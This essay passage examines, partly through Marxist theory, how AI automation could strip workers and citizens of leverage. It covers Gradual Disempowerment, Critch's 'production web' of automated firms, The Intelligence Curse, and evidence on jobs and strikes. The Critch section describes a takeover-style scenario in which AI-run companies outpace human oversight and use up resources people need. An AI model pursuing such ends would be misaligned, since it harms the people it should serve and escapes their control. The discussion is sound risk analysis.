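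Workers would lose their leverage in a fully automated economy whichever description is correct, because employers could do without them. Whether that economy yields surplus value does depend on the description.

Villarreal takes the idea of a universal machine from *Classical Econophysics*, a book that restates the labour theory of value in terms of information. Such a machine could perform both any computation and any kind of labour. At present only people can do this. An employer can move them from weaving to bookkeeping, which helps explain why labour matters to every industry in a way that coal or cotton doesn't. Villarreal expects universal machines to bring "a new phase of class struggle and the foundation of a new economic logic".

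*Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (Villarreal, 2023) argues against both utopian and dystopian predictions about AI. But class struggle after universal machines could not work as it did in the mills, because people could no longer threaten to withhold labour their opponents needed. People without an economic role can still vote, riot or take up arms, and unemployed people have often organised, but they would be acting as citizens or rebels rather than as workers.

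In *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (2025), the sociologist Larry Liu offers another Marxist reading, in which high technological unemployment is unlikely under capitalism because capital depends on wage labour. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and push wages down, which gives employers less reason to buy expensive machines.

Liu contrasts Marx with the economist David Ricardo, who took the danger more seriously. Ricardo distinguished a country's gross income, which includes wages, from its net income, which consists of profits and rents. A new machine can raise net income while gross income falls, and capitalists don't have to share their gain. The Swiss economist Sismondi mocked this way of counting income by imagining a king alone on his island, turning a crank while automata produced everything England made.

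Liu's mechanism can preserve jobs but not workers' leverage. If a machine does a job for $10,000 a year, a worker can keep that job only by accepting about the same pay, and still less when the machine gets cheaper. Eventually she can't live on the wage. The researcher Matthew Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence before 2045.

### Institutions that stop needing people

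AI safety researchers have reached a similar worry without drawing on Marx. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI ever seizes power.

One argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people, though imperfectly. People keep them in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy. Institutions also have to look after people because companies need staff, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. When AI does this work instead, institutions lose that reason to look after people. People's deliberate choices also lose influence, since people without wages can buy very little.

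Many institutions already have incentives that conflict with what people want. A company may profit from selling something addictive, but some of its employees will delay the work. AI systems that replace them may follow the incentive more efficiently. Companies that grow rich from AI can also buy political influence and shape what people read, and the resulting laws and opinions favour still more automation.

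Unions lose leverage as employers replace their members with AI, and businesses increasingly produce for customers other than ordinary people. AI systems take over much of the writing, conversation and art through which people form their opinions. States come to draw their revenue from automated companies and to rely on automated police and soldiers. Crowds then lose a protection they have often relied on, the possibility that soldiers will refuse to fire.

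Each step might look sensible to the person who takes it, and none requires a conspiracy. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, calls liberal democracy a historical "aberration" in an interview that Wilbin summarised. He thinks it emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily.

A Marxist could accept nearly all of this argument, since it derives political power from people's place in production. But Kulveit and his colleagues also think AI could disempower the owners. A chief executive who insists on understanding every decision will be slower than a rival who lets an AI decide. Competition therefore pushes owners to delegate, much as it pushed Marx's spinner to reinvest. The owners may be left with only a legal title, like the landowner in *The German Ideology*.

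Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, told an earlier version of this story in a 2021 LessWrong post. In his "production web", companies automate their management one department at a time and increasingly trade with other automated companies. Their business becomes too fast and complicated for anyone to follow. They grow very productive and eventually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air. Kulveit and colleagues quote a later version that Critch wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

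Critch's idea has a Marxist precedent. In 1905 the Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky imagined an economy in which machines had replaced every worker but one. The last worker would run all the machinery to produce more machines and whatever the capitalists consumed, and capital would keep growing. Rosa Luxemburg thought it absurd for an economy to produce machines only to produce more machines. A related objection, raised in PESA Agora, is the question of who will buy the products once automation has left workers unemployed. In Critch's production web, other companies buy them.

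Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that Critch's story seemed to depend on badly aligned AI. If each company's AI were really trying to help its shareholders, it would warn them long before they ran out of air. This is a strong objection to the story's ending but a weaker one to its earlier stages, because an AI could serve its shareholders faithfully while the company stopped employing, supplying or listening to anybody else.

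In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* on grounds that Marxists should welcome. He objects that the society in its scenario slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback in the scenario always makes the danger worse, he says, whereas people who see a danger coming also organise against it. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail make it fail, whether or not it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself cause upheaval before such AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity".

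Jedlička is probably right that people won't accept all this quietly, and opposition to data centres has already cost AI companies money. But opponents need some means of winning, and his objection is strongest while employers and governments still depend on people. Kulveit's argument is about what happens as that dependence disappears, so the timing matters more than either side's general view of history.

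Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI revenue, reserving some decisions for humans and strengthening democratic institutions. They also want research on keeping whole societies, as well as individual AI systems, aligned with human interests. The blogger thezvi praises their paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* but says he doesn't know "any good proposed solutions".

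### AI as oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who are more hopeful about solutions, compare advanced AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Economists speak of a resource curse because countries with a lot of oil or minerals often have poorer citizens and worse governments than one would expect. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to build schools, since educated people earn more and pay more tax, but one that depends on oil has less reason to, because it mainly needs to get the oil to port.

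Drago and Laine think AI would affect companies as well as states, and more severely than oil does, because oil needs some workers and eventually runs out, while AI keeps improving. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then to replace layers of management from the bottom up, because any company that held back would lose to its competitors. Governments would draw more of their income from AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, so a large rise in that share would be a warning sign.

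The comparison with oil states supports more than one prediction. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money.

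Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build hospitals to keep the population quiet when they face a credible threat of revolt. This is close to a Marxist account of the welfare state, and it suggests that people without economic leverage can still win concessions. Drago and Laine answer that such rulers can return to repression whenever the threat fades. With AI surveillance and cheap armed drones, they might never face such a threat.

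Norway did much better than either country. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. But Norway was a stable democracy with competent officials before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study that found most countries became less democratic after finding oil, unless they were already fairly democratic. A country would therefore be wise to build strong institutions before AI replaces its workers.

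Some scholars dispute the resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using records that go back to 1800, found in 2011 that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did begin to hinder democracy around the end of the 1970s, after governments had taken oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, nationalisation helped cause this effect by letting rulers fund their governments with oil instead of taxes. A socialist who wants the state to own AI would first have to make sure that citizens controlled the state.

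Drago and Laine's view of history resembles Marx's. They describe how bronze, which was scarce, let a small elite in chariots dominate the battlefield, until iron let states arm whole infantries and power spread more widely. Societies that didn't adapt lost to those that did. Competition between states could be the mechanism that Elster found missing in Cohen's theory. But competition selects for strength, and the strongest arrangement need not be good for workers. If AI makes people unnecessary, competition may favour states that neglect them.

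The two writers' politics are far from Marx's. They praise capitalism and democracy for rewarding people who help others. They also reject a single national AI project, partly because Stalin used the supposedly temporary dictatorship of the proletariat to build a stronger state with no reason to wither away. Instead, they want to protect against AI disasters without centralising control, spread AI widely in forms that make people more productive, and strengthen democratic institutions.

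Drago and Laine admit that companies that keep people involved would eventually lose to those that don't, so tools that help workers can only delay their replacement. In the long run they want AI's "ownership, and control" to be widely distributed, so that people still have a place in the economy when nobody needs their labour. A Marxist could point out that this is a redistribution of the means of production, though to individuals and not to society as a whole.

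### Can the owners give it away?

Anthropic's chief executive shares much of this worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) recognises that democracy depends partly on the economy needing the population, and that this bargain could break down if the need disappears. Fortune (2026) reports his warning that AI could create "personal fortunes well into the trillions" and give their owners outsize political influence. He has also said he is uncomfortable with how much power a few AI companies have acquired, "almost overnight, almost by accident".

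Amodei supports progressive taxation and wants the people who profit most from AI to give away both wealth and power. He thinks Rockefeller and Carnegie felt some obligation to do the same. He also suggests, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), that rich companies might keep paying employees "long after they are no longer providing economic value".

*The Intelligence Curse*, published the year before, makes a good objection to relying on such generosity. Drago and Laine warn people to worry about whether any arrangement in which they have no power will last, however comfortable it is. A founder who gave away 80 per cent of $1 trillion would still have $200 billion, and would have decided where the other $800 billion went. An employee paid to do nothing could not resist a pay cut by threatening to resign.

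Amodei fears that a few people will have too much power, and Marxists would expect him to fear this if he were honest about his position. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which even those people have lost control. Expropriating the owners would remedy Amodei's problem but not Kulveit's, because the automated company would keep operating under its new owners. A workers' council that let AI make its plans, write its reports and police its streets could become as powerless as a board of shareholders.

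A Marxist can reply that common ownership would at least mean people no longer had to work to eat. Marx looked forward to a reduction in necessary work, and in the third volume of *Capital* he wrote that the "realm of freedom" begins only where labour imposed by need ends. Full automation under democratic control could be close to what he wanted. But workers would have to win that control while employers still needed their labour, because striking would give them little leverage afterwards.

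### Have workers lost leverage yet?

The evidence on employment is much less dramatic than these scenarios. Liu reports that job advertisements on Indeed fell by 45 per cent for software development and 32 per cent for finance between late 2022 and the end of 2023. Freelance writers and translators also lost work to chatbots. But the American labour force grew by about four million between the end of 2022 and September 2024. Interest rates had also risen sharply, which hurts technology companies whether or not they use AI, and the models of 2023 weren't good enough to do most of the jobs that were no longer advertised.

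Later studies used better data. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. That August, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen.

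The payroll study fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies will stop hiring juniors before they fire anyone, but it also fits other explanations, such as a correction after technology companies' hiring spree during the pandemic. Both studies cover a period when models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so they can't rule out faster change. They are also weak evidence about full automation, since a 13 per cent fall in one group's employment could be the beginning of a collapse or a one-time adjustment.

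Strikes are a better test of workers' leverage than employment figures, as the dockers show. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios couldn't produce new scripts without them. If a studio kept filming through the next strike with scripts written by AI, that would be stronger evidence about workers' power than any change in the number of writers.

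### The people who train the models

Some of the workers with the most leverage over AI work for the companies that build it. The clearest case of collective action at a leading AI company came in November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Their threat got him reinstated within five days of his dismissal. The employees also had money at stake, because a sale of their shares was pending.

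After Google employees protested against a drone contract in 2018, the company decided not to renew it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London were trying to join a union, partly because of the company's military ties. Workers whose skills are less scarce have organised too. In 2023 more than 150 people in Nairobi who had moderated content or labelled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form a union, but their employers could more easily move the work elsewhere.

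In July 2026, employees of AI companies addressed the pace of development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, two months before Amodei's essay of nearly the same title. An open letter puts pressure on managers, but they still decide how fast to develop AI.

A strike at several companies at once could force a pause that none of them is willing to make alone. If the researchers at both companies in the two-developer example refused to train the next model, both would have to stop, and neither would fall behind. American antitrust law generally exempts workers who organise in a union, whereas rival companies that agree to restrict what they produce can get into legal trouble. But labour law might not protect a strike over the risk of extinction as it protects one over pay, and researchers in China or at a company that hadn't joined could carry on.

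Marxists usually assume that workers' class interests will push them towards collective action, but many of these researchers own shares, which gives them a financial reason not to take it. Coxon left individually rather than as part of a group.

The leverage AI researchers get from being able to strike may not last long. A company still needs its researchers because AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, as METR found at Anthropic. If the company's models learn to make those contributions, it could train the next model during a strike.
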